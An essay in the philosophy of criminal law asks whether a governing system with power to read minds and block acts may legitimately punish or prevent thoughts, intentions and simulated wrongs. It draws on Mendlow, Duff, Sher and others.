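# Preventing Thought Crimes and Simulated Wrongs: What a Powerful Governing System May Legitimately Do

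## Thoughts, plans, simulations and the power to stop them

Criminal courts do not punish people for their thoughts alone. The Roman jurist Ulpian stated this principle in the early third century: *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*, or "no one suffers a penalty for a thought". The emperor Justinian's lawyers later copied the line into the Digest, their collection of Roman legal writing (48.19.18). In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow writes that hardly anyone questions the maxim today, but that its justification remains "something of a mystery".

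For most of that time the mystery had few practical consequences, because the authorities could not see or stop thoughts, let alone punish them systematically. Here, a governing system means whatever holds final power to make and enforce rules over a population, whether a state, a world government or a machine. If such a system could detect plans and fantasies, block the acts they lead to, and look inside computer simulations, it could do many things that nobody has ever needed to forbid. People would have to decide which of these it may do.

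### The act requirement

Modern criminal codes contain a version of Ulpian's rule. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures, a person is guilty of an offence only if their liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something they were physically able to do. An "act" means a bodily movement. Reflexes, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis don't count as voluntary.

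New York has the same rule. The statute on the New York State Senate's page *Requirements for criminal liability in general and for offenses of strict liability* makes a voluntary act or omission the minimal requirement for criminal liability, so a guilty mind alone is not a crime. The statute also recognises offences of "strict liability", for which the conduct is enough and the state of mind doesn't matter.

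The mind still matters. Most offences in the Model Penal Code depend on whether the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and tipping a powder into a neighbour's tea may be murder or an accident depending on what the person thought the powder was. The act requirement rules out liability for the mental part alone. In a later essay, *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, Mendlow defends the stricter precept that punishment should always target the criminal action, never the accompanying mental state as a wrong of its own. He thinks existing law may in a sense punish thought regularly, and he sees some merit in the complaint that certain terrorism and hate-crime laws do so under the guise of punishing conduct.

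The Treason Act of 1351, an English statute still in force, seems to contradict the maxim because it makes it treason to "compass or imagine" the sovereign's death. But it also requires an open deed as proof. Judges have sometimes accepted a letter or a spoken threat as the deed, so the protection is rather weak.

### Six cases

The rest is easier to follow with particular people in view.

- The daydreamer pictures himself killing his neighbour. He enjoys the picture and has no intention of doing it.
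- The intender has firmly decided to kill his neighbour, but has taken no step towards it.
- The buyer has made the same decision and has bought the poison.
- The novelist writes a book in which a man poisons his neighbour.
- The player poisons a neighbour in a computer game.
- The simulator runs a computer model of a neighbour, detailed enough that it might feel, and poisons that.

The daydreamer and the intender both have only mere thoughts, meaning beliefs, desires, fantasies or intentions on which the person has not acted, but they are very different men. The philosopher of criminal law R. A. Duff, whom Mendlow quotes, points out that a fantasy can be complete inside the head, whereas an intention that never leads to action has failed as an intention. Mendlow adds that wanting to kill someone, which may be common, commits a person to nothing, but intending to kill commits him to watching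 for an opportunity, taking it when it comes, and avoiding anything that would make the killing impossible. If he is rational, he must either go through with it or give up the intention.

An unexecuted intention is a settled decision to do something that the person has not yet taken any step to carry out. If a man decides to kill his neighbour and then tells his brother, or writes the decision in his diary, he has acted and produced evidence against himself. His intention is still unexecuted, because neither act was meant to bring about the killing or make it easier.

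The buyer has crossed that boundary. The wrong he intends is a planned wrong, because he has begun to prepare it. The Model Penal Code treats possession as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or knew he had control of it for long enough to have got rid of it. Keeping the bottle in his cupboard therefore satisfies the act requirement, but that alone doesn't make him guilty, since the requirement is only a minimum. Roman law was stricter. The Cornelian law on murderers and poisoners, which appears in the same book of the Digest as Ulpian's maxim, punished people who prepared, sold or kept poison in order to kill.

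The cases of the novelist, the player and the simulator involve simulated wrongs, which are wrongs that someone depicts or enacts in fiction, a game, an image or a computer simulation. Ulpian's maxim gives these three very little protection, because typing a chapter and pressing a button are voluntary bodily movements and so meet the act requirement for punishment. The novelist and the player need another defense, and the obvious one is that no one gets hurt.

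The United States Supreme Court has reasoned partly along these lines. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it struck down a state law against privately possessing obscene material. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, distinguishing them from images of real children, who are harmed when the images are made. As Mendlow reads the two decisions, the government's only remaining justification was the material's effect on the viewer's mind, and the Court held that controlling people's private thoughts cannot justify a criminal law.

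Someone running a simulation can't confidently use that defence, because if the simulated neighbour can feel, the poisoning happens to somebody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for moral harm to conscious beings inside a computation. It is easily confused with "thoughtcrime", which is a forbidden thought and needs no victim. Jones (2010), in *Ancient & modern*, connects that word with George Orwell's novel *1984*.

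### Punishing and preventing

Punishment is a burden that an authority imposes as censure for a wrong already done. The authority must intend the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains that a civil court's compensation order may leave the defendant poorer, but only as a side effect of compensating the plaintiff. A criminal sentence that left the offender no worse off would have failed as a punishment.

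Prevention stops the wrong from occurring. According to the encyclopedia, a criminal law that worked perfectly would have nobody to punish, because every would-be murderer would have refrained, so each punishment is a partial failure of the law. But whether prevention is legitimate depends largely on the method, and four methods differ enough to need separate names.

Persuasion works on a person's reasons and leaves him to make up his own mind. A police officer who tells a man to drop his plan to murder his neighbour is persuading him, and so, on Duff's account, is an officer who reminds him of the penalty for murder. Obstruction makes the act fail without changing the man's mind. A chemist might refuse to sell him poison, or someone might knock the cup from his hand, but he may still want his neighbour dead and try again tomorrow. Restraint goes further, because a man in a cell loses the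 power to do nearly everything, including commit the murder. The last method is to alter his mind, by a drug or otherwise, so that the intention disappears.

Surveillance prevents something only if somebody acts on what it reveals or the person being watched changes course because of it, so it is not a fifth method. But the other four may all depend on it, since an official who wants to intervene early has to know whom to visit.

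Only some of these methods can prevent a mere thought. A daydreamer performs no act that a government could obstruct, and he can still daydream in prison. To stop the daydream, the government would have to talk him out of it or interfere with his mind. This is one reason why preventing thoughts raises such different questions from preventing murders, which locks and guards can often stop.

Theorists also disagree about which methods the state may use. Duff holds that until a person has begun to commit the crime, respect for him as a responsible agent requires the state to rely on persuasion, because forcible intervention denies him the chance to desist for himself. Mendlow doubts this. He argues that if the evidence of a firm commitment is unambiguous, continuing to give the person the benefit of the doubt looks naïve, and stopping him may take his powers of self-government more seriously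 than waiting does. In his view, the state may question the person, argue with him, follow him, and stand ready to thwart him. It may not make him abandon his intention with drugs or gas, or by hypnotising him against his will with light and sound, even if the procedure never touches his body.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves a switch that sends an electronic signal to someone's brain, with the sole effect that he does not act wrongly. The example leaves open how the signal works. It might remove the buyer's intention, which would alter his mind. Or it might leave the intention intact and freeze his arm as he reaches for the cup, which is closer to obstruction, although the obstacle is inside his head. The neighbour is equally safe in both cases, so anyone who objects to one design and accepts the other must care about something besides the neighbour's safety.

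### What greater power changes

Many of the traditional reasons for leaving thoughts alone are practical. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, considered a fixed design to do an unlawful act almost as heinous as the act itself, but wrote that courts could not punish it because no earthly tribunal can "search the heart". James Fitzjames Stephen, the Victorian judge, predicted that punishing every improper thought would make everyone a criminal and fill people's lives with trials for offences that no one could prove. In the twentieth century, H. L. A. Hart added that trying to find the guilty would involve vast intrusions on privacy and liberty.

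Blackstone's reason for not punishing intentions was that a tribunal cannot search the heart, and a device that read intentions reliably would remove that reason. Stephen's worry about proof would also disappear, and a legislature could meet the rest of his objection by punishing only the gravest thoughts, much as it now punishes only some bad acts. Hart's reason holds up better, because reading everyone's mind would itself be the kind of intrusion he feared. But his objection is to the search, so it gives no reason to spare someone who freely confesses an intention or whose intention an official discovers by accident.

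Mendlow concludes that these considerations give governments good reason to treat thoughts as unpunishable but do not show that punishing a thought would wrong the thinker. He draws a comparison with torture. One reason against torture is that it produces unreliable information, but the basic reason is what it does to the victim, and that reason would still apply if the technique were more reliable. To show that thought is protected for this second kind of reason requires a moral argument, and Mendlow's is that punishing thoughts is an indirect way of controlling minds.

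The power to block acts weakens one of the better arguments for punishing a firm intention to kill, which is that the intention puts somebody in danger. If the governing system can reliably stop every poisoning, a person who intends one endangers no one, and the argument loses most of its force just when punishing him becomes feasible. There may still be some case against him, since Mendlow thinks that a man who aims at another's death wrongs him even when there is no appreciable risk of success. But a government that can already guarantee the intended victim's safety needs a reason other than danger to punish the intention.

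### Doing good and having the right to

Even a complete account of which interventions do good would leave open who, if anyone, may carry them out. Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others, and it neither guarantees good results nor follows from them. A legislature may have every right to ban a drug, yet do far more harm than it prevents because the ban hands production to criminal gangs. Conversely, suppose a university moot court, where law students practise, tries a real thief fairly and arrives at exactly the fine he deserves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the court still has no power to make him attend or to take his money, and its members would be committing crimes if they used force to do either. This is true even when the official courts will do nothing.

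Philosophers disagree about why punishment should be left to the state. Some hold that only the state can speak for everyone it coerces, so private punishment, however well done, cannot achieve what justifies punishment. Others think that anyone could achieve it in principle, but that private punishers would make more mistakes, treat similar offenders differently, and escape public scrutiny. The disagreement matters more as the punisher's power grows. If a machine made fewer mistakes than any court, that would meet part of the second objection but not the first, because accuracy doesn't entitle a punisher to speak for the people it coerces.

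The powers of officials and private persons also differ less for prevention than for punishment. Private persons as well as the police may use reasonable force to stop a crime that is about to happen. A dinner guest who sees the buyer emptying his bottle into the neighbour's glass may seize his wrist, but she may not imprison him afterwards as punishment. A governing system that blocked every poisoning might claim the same permission, but the permission doesn't obviously extend that far, because the guest acted once, on what she saw, whereas the system would have to watch everyone all the time.

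## Whether a thought can be wrong, and why it is not punished

The simplest defence of the daydreamer and the intender would be that neither has done anything wrong. If thoughts were as innocent as sneezing, a government would need no special principle to stop it punishing people for them. The philosopher George Sher argues, in a 2019 article and a 2021 book both called *A Wild West of the Mind*, that the mind is a "morality-free zone", where morality neither forbids nor requires any thought.

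Samuel Director (2022), in *The Sheriff in Our Minds*, sets out the scope of this claim before arguing against it. Sher allows that a cruel fantasy may reveal a bad character, and that a belief may go against the evidence. He also leaves aside thoughts that accompany an act. Pushing a man out of the path of a train differs morally from pushing him to hurt him because the pusher's intention is different. Sher's claim covers only thoughts that stay private, including intentions. On his view, a man who has firmly decided to poison his neighbour breaks no moral rule until he begins to act.

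### A mind without rules

One of Sher's reasons is that rules about thoughts have no clear boundaries. A rule against shooting a man covers a definite series of events, from the decision to pull the trigger to the bullet entering his body. A rule against thinking about shooting him would spread through the mind "like dye poured into water", because people have little control over which thought comes next. To follow the rule, a person would have to keep his mind off the wrongs the man has done him, films in which people like that man get shot, and, while at the gun range, their next meeting.

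According to Philip Swenson's *Risky Thoughts* (2023), Sher's book treats the burden of steering one's thoughts as a reason in itself against restricting them. Sher compares private thought to conversation. People who talk politics with strangers keep to safe subjects and rarely get anywhere, and a person who has to listen for an internal censor limits his own thinking in the same way.

Sher also thinks that minds are too separate for a private thought to wrong anybody. A person's thoughts often have little to do with what is happening around him, and the people in them are "only shadow people", to whom he can owe nothing. When the daydreamer pictures the poisoning, the man who dies exists only in his head, and the real neighbour is unharmed.

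Director replies that one act can lead to another, just as one thought can. If Smith knows that buying a gun would make him far more likely to kill Jones, then buying it is wrong, and if driving down Jones's street would throw him into a murderous rage, he ought to take another road. This reply is fair, but it answers the point about boundaries better than the point about burden, because avoiding a train of thought requires watching one's own mind, which is harder than avoiding one street. Director accepts that people may control the step from one act to the next better than the step from one thought to the next, but calls this a difference of degree.

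Director next argues that it doesn't matter morally whether a thought stays inside the head. Suppose Smith stands alone on a mountaintop and says aloud that the Holocaust was justified, and nobody ever hears him. It would be odd to condemn the remark but excuse the same sentence when he merely thinks it, so Director concludes that Sher must excuse both. But then Sher would also have to excuse a German who votes for Hitler in 1933 out of hatred of Jews, knowing that Hitler will win anyway and that no one will learn how he voted. Director thinks this vote is plainly wrong because endorsing evil ideas or people is wrong, other things being equal.

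The ballot is an awkward example because, unlike the remark on the mountain, it is counted. The principle about endorsement may still be sound. It explains why a scholar who thinks about rape in order to condemn it does nothing wrong. It also seems to imply that the daydreamer does nothing wrong, provided he enjoys picturing the killing without approving of it.

Director's other argument for finding him guilty is that people can suffer harms they never feel. Alastair's friends constantly fantasise about stealing his money and killing him in grotesque ways. They never act on the fantasies or mention them, and Alastair, who wants his friends to think well of him, never finds out. Director judges that his life is going worse than it would with kinder friends, much as a husband's life goes worse if his wife is secretly unfaithful. That may be true, but to show that an unfelt harm can also be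 a wrong, Director uses the examples of a neighbour who secretly watches someone shower and of the friends gossiping about Alastair. Spying and gossiping are acts, and in the original story the friends kept silent, so neither example shows that a silent fantasy wrongs the person it is about.

Director also considers possible replies from Sher, such as that the friends harm only a shadow of Alastair. He answers that the friends would say, if asked, that they meant Alastair himself, which seems right.

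Thoughts that accompany acts raise a further puzzle. A boxer who hits his Jewish opponent partly from hatred of Jews does something worse than a boxer who only wants to win. Director cannot see how the hatred makes the blow worse if the hatred is not wrong by itself. He considers the answer that the combination is worse than the sum of its parts, but finds it too convenient. Yet things that are innocent separately are often wrong in combination. For example, a man may drink three whiskies, and he may drive home, but he may not drive home straight after drinking them.

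Sher's view has more difficulty with prejudiced beliefs than with fantasies. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that beliefs can wrong people, and an example from Mendlow makes the claim plausible. A man discovers that a colleague believes him to be miserly and dishonest because of his ethnicity. The man will resent this and want an apology, and he will be no more willing to forgive if the colleague pleads that the prejudice is ingrained and involuntary. Sher can say that the belief is irrational and shows a bad character, but that would better explain why the man thinks less of his colleague than why he wants an apology.

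Sher objects to a moral rule against irrational beliefs on the ground that suppressing them leaves a person "divided against himself", with conscious thoughts that no longer express his true nature. Swenson answers that the rules of good reasoning already forbid such beliefs, so a moral rule may add little to that harm. None of this justifies punishing the prejudiced colleague. Even Mendlow, who thinks the belief wrongs its target, suggests that involuntary states of mind may warrant blame but not punishment.

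### Thoughts too risky to have

Swenson's main objection to Sher is that some thoughts are wrong because they make terrible acts too likely. He holds that only avoidable acts can be wrong, so he condemns dwelling on a thought or forming an intention, but not a state of mind that simply arrives.

Sher's book gives three answers to this. First, it isn't always wrong to raise the risk that one will later behave badly. Second, most people who secretly despise some group are too principled or too prudent to show it, so their nasty thoughts seldom endanger anyone. Third, even when a thought makes a bad act more likely, the thinker still decides whether to do it.

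Swenson accepts most of this but thinks Sher gives too much weight to having the final say. Suppose Peter is about to hide a gun in a restaurant bathroom. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Michael will find it and murder someone, Peter must not hide it. Peter's duty is about as strong if there is an 80 per cent chance that he will come back for the gun and murder someone himself, even though he would have the final say. Now suppose he must hide the gun either for a murderous automaton, which has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, or for himself, with a 99 per cent chance. He ought to hide it for the automaton. Swenson concludes that being able to stop oneself matters only to the extent that it makes murder less likely.

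Some people almost always do what they have decided to do. If such a man decides to kill his neighbour tomorrow, it is little reassurance that he could still change his mind. Swenson's other extreme case, taken from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, is a shipowner who believes against all the evidence that his ship is seaworthy and suppresses each doubt. If he keeps the belief, he will almost certainly send sailors to their deaths.

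The rules Swenson draws from these cases are mild. People should not deliberately take up a thought they know is too risky, they should try to turn away when they notice one, and every few weeks or so they should consider whether their thoughts are falling into dangerous habits. A professor who privately regards his students as spoiled brats might remind himself now and then of their good qualities. Nobody has to monitor his thoughts all day, because the burden of doing so counts against any duty to do it. Swenson suspects that he and Sher therefore differ only in degree. But Sher's thesis is absolute, and the intention to kill is a serious counterexample to it.

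If Sher were right that no thought can be wrong, no one could deserve punishment for a thought, however well a machine could read it. But his view fails for intentions, although someone who merely daydreams about doing wrong still has a good defence. Any immunity for people who intend to do wrong therefore needs a different justification.

### Harm, blame and proof

Lawyers have usually said that thoughts are not punished because they do no harm, are not blameworthy, or cannot be proved. Mendlow rejects all three reasons in the case of a firm intention to kill.

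In a 1962 book on criminal law, P. J. Fitzgerald reported the argument from harm, a common view that mere thoughts and intentions threaten so little harm that punishing them isn't worth the loss of liberty. The argument draws on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mendlow compares the intention to kill with reckless driving and keeping volatile explosives, which legislatures readily criminalize. A competent person who has the means to kill and has decided to do so after long reflection may be at least as dangerous. It would be irrational to fear a man merely because he meant to kill you if lethal intentions carried no real danger.

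He also cites psychological findings that people who have invested in a decision are reluctant to reopen it. They remember their past decisions as better justified than they were, adjust too little to new evidence, and give more credence to evidence that suits them. These findings concern decisions in general and don't measure how many people who intend to commit murder do so, but they make it hard to believe that a firm intention has no effect on what someone later does.

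The argument from harm therefore supports a fairly strong presumption against punishing beliefs and daydreams, but a very weak one against punishing dangerous intentions. Even for beliefs, the presumption isn't absolute. Authoritarian governments zealously punish heterodox opinions because they find them threatening, and Mendlow thinks these governments may not be entirely wrong about the threat. Reliable mind-reading would weaken the presumption further, because an official who could tell the few dangerous intentions from the many idle wishes would no longer have to spare them all to avoid punishing people for harmless ones.

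The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan deny that a person is culpable for an intention alone, because he still controls the danger. In their view, a reckless driver has created a risk he can no longer control, while someone who intends to kill can still remove the risk by changing his mind. Mendlow answers that giving up a firm intention is far from easy. He adds that the public may properly condemn someone who acquires a very deadly weapon and stores it safely, or who gets hold of nuclear launch codes, even though that person fully controls the danger. He thinks Alexander and Ferzan show at most that an intention is less culpable before the person acts on it.

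Mendlow doesn't think the wrong lies mainly in the risk, either. People ordinarily have a conclusive moral reason not to kill, and this is almost always a conclusive reason not to intend to kill. (In his bizarre exception, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to commit a murder the next afternoon, whether or not the murder takes place.) If the intention were not a wrong, a neighbour who learned of it could think less of the intender, but couldn't ask him how he dared, demand that he give up the plan, or expect an apology. Mendlow finds this hard to accept, and so will most people who imagine themselves as the neighbour.

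But people resent many things that no court should deal with, such as a friend's betrayal of a confidence. Mendlow connects resentment to the criminal law by arguing that it is everyone's business when someone knowingly creates an impermissible risk. That argument works for a capable poisoner. A bungler who could never succeed creates no such risk, so only the wrong to the neighbour remains, and it is less clear why the state should respond to that.

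Some writers draw the line at action. Francis Wharton, a nineteenth-century American jurist, thought that an intention loses its immunity once it "makes an impress on the outside world", as when a thief orders false keys. Mendlow objects that this names a difference between acts and thoughts without explaining why it matters. Blackstone's explanation was that carrying out a crime takes more obstinacy in wickedness than entertaining the idea of it. That would make a murder worse than the intention to commit it, but it wouldn't show that intending a murder is less bad than stealing a bicycle, which legislatures punish. Some thoughts are culpable, so a general lack of culpability can't be the basis for an absolute ban on punishing thought. If it could, even a mind-reading device wouldn't weaken the ban.

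Blackstone's argument that a court cannot punish what it cannot know is narrower than it looks. If he meant only that nobody can prove an intention that has left no outward sign, that applies equally to a perfectly hidden burglary. Commentators usually credit him with a stronger claim, that nobody can prove an intention until the person takes some step to carry it out. Mendlow argues that this claim is probably false.

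American courts can already find that someone had an intention even if he took no steps to carry it out. A federal statute punishes carjacking with intent to kill or seriously harm, and in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) the Supreme Court held that a conditional intention is enough. A robber who hopes to hurt nobody but would shoot if he had to is guilty under the statute, even if he does nothing to prepare for the shooting. The proof of Holloway's intention seems to have come only from an accomplice's description of the plan. There had been actual carjackings, so the Court wasn't allowing punishment for an intention alone, but proving the intention posed the same problem as it would have without them.

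What a person says can be better evidence of their intentions than what they do. The legal scholar Glanville Williams imagined a man who walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the hay. His actions don't show which, but a later confession would if the court believed it. People also rely on what others say they will do. Someone sets off for a restaurant because a friend said she would be there at noon. He needs some reason to trust her, but it can be that she has turned up to earlier lunches, even if she has done nothing yet about this one.

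The philosopher Michael Moore points out that good evidence of purely mental acts is rare and that the line between an intention and a wish is blurry. Prosecuting such acts would also depend heavily on confessions, which brings risks of abuse and wrongful conviction. These are strong reasons for generally not punishing intentions, but they don't support an absolute rule, and they would weaken as instruments for detecting intentions improved.

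In *Two Views of First Amendment Thought Privacy* (2016), Adam Kolber quotes Justice Frank Murphy of the United States Supreme Court, who in 1942 called this freedom "absolute of its own nature", on the ground that no government, however oppressive, can reach into people's heads and direct what they think. That reason lasts only as long as governments stay powerless, and it was already weakening a decade ago. Kolber described a 2012 study in which people learned to spell words in their heads so that researchers could decode them from a brain scanner in real time. Computers also did a surprisingly good job of decoding sentences of inner speech in patients who had electrodes connected to their brains before surgery. Still, a transcript of inner speech wouldn't be enough to convict someone of an intention, because the words "I'll kill him" might not show whether the man had decided anything.

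These failures lend some support to the view of Douglas Husak, another philosopher of criminal law. If there is overwhelming evidence that a defendant firmly intends to commit a crime, Husak knows of no principled reason why the lack of an act should make punishment undeserved.

### The chance to repent

One reason not to punish a thought, according to Duff, is that the law should leave a would-be offender a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to repent, even if nobody has much hope that he will take it. This follows from Duff's view that respecting the man means relying on persuasion until the crime itself has begun.

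One attraction of the argument, Mendlow explains, is that it shows why legislatures may sometimes punish preparation but never bare intention. A law against buying poison for a murder shortens the time a man has to change his mind, but he can still do so between deciding and buying. If the law punished the decision itself, he would have no such time, because he would be guilty as soon as he decided. But Mendlow notes that this contrast assumes the law has no defence for people who renounce their intention before anyone intervenes. Adding that defence would restore much of the chance to repent, which would weaken the case for an absolute ban on punishing intention.

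Husak imagines a man with a settled and violent plan, whose friends have tried for years to talk him out of it and failed. On Duff's account, respect for the man rules out punishment until he reaches for his gun. But he could still change his mind then, so the mere possibility that he will can't explain why punishing him becomes respectful at that point and not earlier.

Mendlow thinks the argument also assumes what it has to prove. On this argument, the state should wait until the man has done something punishable, but that assumes intending to kill isn't already punishable. Duff suggested to him in correspondence that the state should instead wait for a "primary wrong", since an intention is wrong only because of the act it aims at. Mendlow replies that an intention to kill is partly wrong in itself, because it puts someone in danger. And if respect for the offender forbade punishing any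 wrong that gets its wrongness from a further act, it would seem to forbid punishing ordinary attempts, which almost nobody wants to legalise.

Duff means respect for responsible agents to be a fixed limit, but after these objections it looks more like a strong presumption. It would still hold up fairly well if minds could be read reliably, because knowing for certain what a man intends today doesn't show that he can't relent tomorrow. Greater power might even strengthen Duff's case, since a governing system that could stop every poisoning at the last moment could give the man time to change his mind with little risk to the intended victim.

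### The importance of thinking

In *Think Again*, Jordan Wallace-Wolf (2021) begins by asking why beliefs and intentions should have the same immunity. Beliefs have an obvious claim to protection, because people exchange them in speech and because a belief does not itself aim at breaking the law. An intention, however, may contribute nothing to the exchange of ideas and may aim at a crime.

American constitutional law has a similar gap. Kolber points out that the courts have never settled whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects all thought or only thought linked to expression. His test case is a blackjack player who improves his odds by counting the visible cards in his head. The player doesn't obviously express anything. If the amendment protects only thought linked to expression, a legislature might be free to ban his mental arithmetic, and an intention to kill would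 hardly be better protected.

Wallace-Wolf argues that the missing reason lies in the nature of thinking. People have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, and part of thinking is believing and intending whatever one takes to be warranted, even when it isn't. A man working out what to do about a neighbour he hates has to be able to reach a conclusion, even a vile one. If reaching the wrong conclusion were a crime, the threat of punishment would distort his reasoning or stop it. The interest in thinking therefore covers odious intentions as well as decent ones.

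This argument doesn't depend on thoughts being hard to prove, and it applies to more cases as mind-reading improves. In his doctoral dissertation, *Mental Privacy* (2020), Wallace-Wolf argues that people need to think by themselves before they think with others, and that exposing a thought too soon disrupts the thinker, much as a guest who arrives early disrupts his host. He objects on related grounds to forcing confessions from suspects, by a mind-reading machine or otherwise, because people also have an interest in thinking about what they have done. He would let the criminal law intervene from the first step towards committing a crime, which is earlier than Duff would generally allow. He admits that his position has a serious drawback, since the authorities may not arrest or punish people who are set on committing crimes but have not taken that step.

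This is the most promising argument so far for a ban without exceptions, but it fits someone who is still deliberating better than someone who has finished. A person may have formed an intention months ago and now think only about when to act on it. Wallace-Wolf can answer that holding an intention is still part of thinking. But someone might then say that carrying it out is part of thinking too, and Wallace-Wolf would need a reason for ending the protection when the person takes the first step.

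A fundamental interest also does not automatically override every other interest. The neighbour has a fundamental interest in staying alive. When someone's firm intention puts the neighbour's life in danger, that person's interest in thinking seems to support a very strong presumption against punishment, which is somewhat weaker than the categorical rule Wallace-Wolf defends.

### Whether thought needs a freedom of its own

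Frederick Schauer (2021), in *Freedom of Thought?*, doubts that there is a distinct freedom of thought to protect. He finds it unclear what would threaten it or how it differs from liberty in general. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin bases freedom of speech on freedom of thought, which she considers necessary for people to develop as thinkers. Schauer accepts that thinking is part of being a person, but so is acting, and he thinks Shiffrin needs to explain more fully how the two differ and what might threaten thinking.

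Leaving aside the theory of punishment, Schauer also sees no profound difference between penalising a thought and highly effective persuasion, especially when the target understands what is going on. "Don't smoke" and "If I were you, I wouldn't smoke" may differ only in tone, or in what might happen to someone who ignores them. Anyone who objects specifically to *punishing* thoughts must therefore explain what sets punishment apart from other kinds of coercion. Schauer is inclined to think the difference matters less than people suppose.

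Argument differs from penalty in at least one way. Someone who is unmoved by a good argument against killing his neighbour can keep his intention without suffering for it, which he could not do if the intention carried a prison sentence. Schauer could reply that people also suffer for their thoughts when others hold them in contempt, and that hardly anyone considers contempt for a would-be murderer unjust.

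Andrew Koppelman (2021), in *In Praise of Evil Thoughts*, worries more about that sort of loss. He understands freedom of thought as freedom from social tyranny, not specifically from law. It is the capacity to think for oneself and face shocking ideas without shrinking from them. This is close to what Sher fears losing to the internal censor, and it would become more valuable as mind-reading improved. But as an argument against punishment, it applies better to the daydreamer and the novelist than to someone who has formed an intention, because he has adopted the shocking idea and is no longer exploring it.

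If Schauer is right, thoughts are protected only by the general presumption in favour of liberty. Reliable mind-reading would then matter a great deal, because much of the protection that people credit to a principle would turn out to have come from the difficulty of reading minds. Mendlow shares Schauer's impatience with the standard platitudes but still defends an absolute ban on punishing thoughts. He argues from what a government may do to a mind by force to what it may punish.

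## Whether a government may stop a thought that it may not punish

Mendlow's argument has two premises, and he thinks American law already takes both for granted.

1. The state may punish a kind of wrong only if it may, in principle, stop wrongs of that kind by force simply because they are wrong.
2. The state may never forcibly disrupt a thought simply because the thought is wrong.
3. Therefore, the state may not punish thoughts.

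He calls the first premise the Enforceability Constraint. The second rests on a right of mental integrity, a right against direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. Since the argument doesn't assume that thoughts are harmless, blameless or hard to prove, it would still apply if a machine could read minds perfectly. But the words "simply because the thought is wrong" leave the state free to stop a thought for some other reason. A government might have no right to punish a man for intending to poison his neighbour, but still be allowed to remove the intention in an emergency.

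### From stopping to punishing

The police can enforce a criminal law by arresting offenders for trial or by stopping an offence while it is happening. If a man is selling loose cigarettes illegally, an officer may take them from his hand, and if he is making a bomb, she may escort him out of his laboratory. She may have other reasons to step in, such as protecting the public, but she doesn't need them. Mendlow observes that in criminal law, a government never has the power to punish conduct without also having the power to stop it. In other areas of law, a court may often award damages for conduct that it could not have forbidden in advance and that the victim had no right to stop by force.

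Mendlow argues that the link in criminal law between stopping and punishing is no accident. He considers a supposed wrong that the state may not stop by force on the ground that it is wrong, where the objection is to stopping it at all and not to some injury the police cause along the way. He then asks what could explain the objection. The conduct may be innocent, like sex between consenting adults, or too minor for the criminal law, in which case the state obviously may not punish it either. Or the conduct may be wrong and dangerous, but the person has a right to engage in it, as may be true of certain kinds of speech. Stopping him by force would then violate his right. Mendlow argues that punishing him afterwards for the same reason would violate it too, because punishment imposes terrible consequences on him.

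The step from forbidding force to forbidding terrible consequences is plausible for familiar rights. A government that let people attend church but jailed them on their way home would not respect their right to worship. The step is less secure for mild penalties, as Mendlow admits, because a small fine may not be a terrible consequence. The argument might therefore permit some light punishments for thought.

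He doesn't claim to have fully justified the Enforceability Constraint. He also argues that without it, thought would be a strange exception, the only kind of crime that the state could punish but could never stop merely on the ground that it was a crime. This evidence would be weaker if there were other exceptions.

A chemist who makes methamphetamine in a treehouse seems to be an exception to the Enforceability Constraint. The police can stop him only by cutting down the tree, which would paralyse him. They may not do that, but a court may still punish him. Mendlow answers that the chemist has a right not to be paralysed but no right to make methamphetamine. If the police found a ladder, they could climb up and lead him away. Even if every drug laboratory were in a fortified treehouse, so that reasonable force could never stop one, the obstacle would still be practical. The constraint forbids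 punishment only where stopping the conduct would be wrong in principle.

Speech is another apparent exception. Under the American doctrine of prior restraint, the authorities may not block certain statements in advance even though a court may punish the speaker later. The Supreme Court reasons that it is hard to know beforehand what someone will say and that the line between lawful and unlawful speech is often fine. It also reasons that a criminal defendant gets a trial and appeals before the penalty takes effect, whereas a censor's order silences the speaker at once. Mendlow points out that these reasons concern timing and procedure. Once a trial has established that a statement is defamatory, a judge may order the defendant not to repeat it.

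A witness who refuses to testify is more of a problem for Mendlow. A court may jail her for contempt, and officers may carry her to the witness box. If she still says nothing, they can force an answer only by hurting her or by working directly on her mind, perhaps with a drug that makes people talk. Most people would object to the drug even if it had no side effects. But if forcing her to answer is wrong in principle, the Enforceability Constraint implies that courts may not punish her silence either, which few lawyers would accept. Mendlow could say that only the method is objectionable, as with the tree. But a ladder would have solved the treehouse problem, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for the witness.

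### Being under the influence

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez offers a different counterexample, the offence of being under the influence of drugs. He claims that the state may punish people for this but may never forcibly disrupt their intoxication on the ground that it is a crime. Mendlow (2020), in *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?*, calls the example dubious.

There are at least two ways to doubt it. First, the offence may really be an indirect way of punishing people for taking drugs. It would then satisfy the Enforceability Constraint, because the police may take a pill out of someone's hand. Second, suppose an officer carried a harmless spray that made people sober within seconds. If she may use it on a man simply because his intoxication is a crime, then the state may stop the intoxication it punishes. If that is no reason to alter someone's state of mind, perhaps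 intoxication alone shouldn't be a crime. But this last answer gives up an existing offence to save a principle that Mendlow presents as a feature of existing law.

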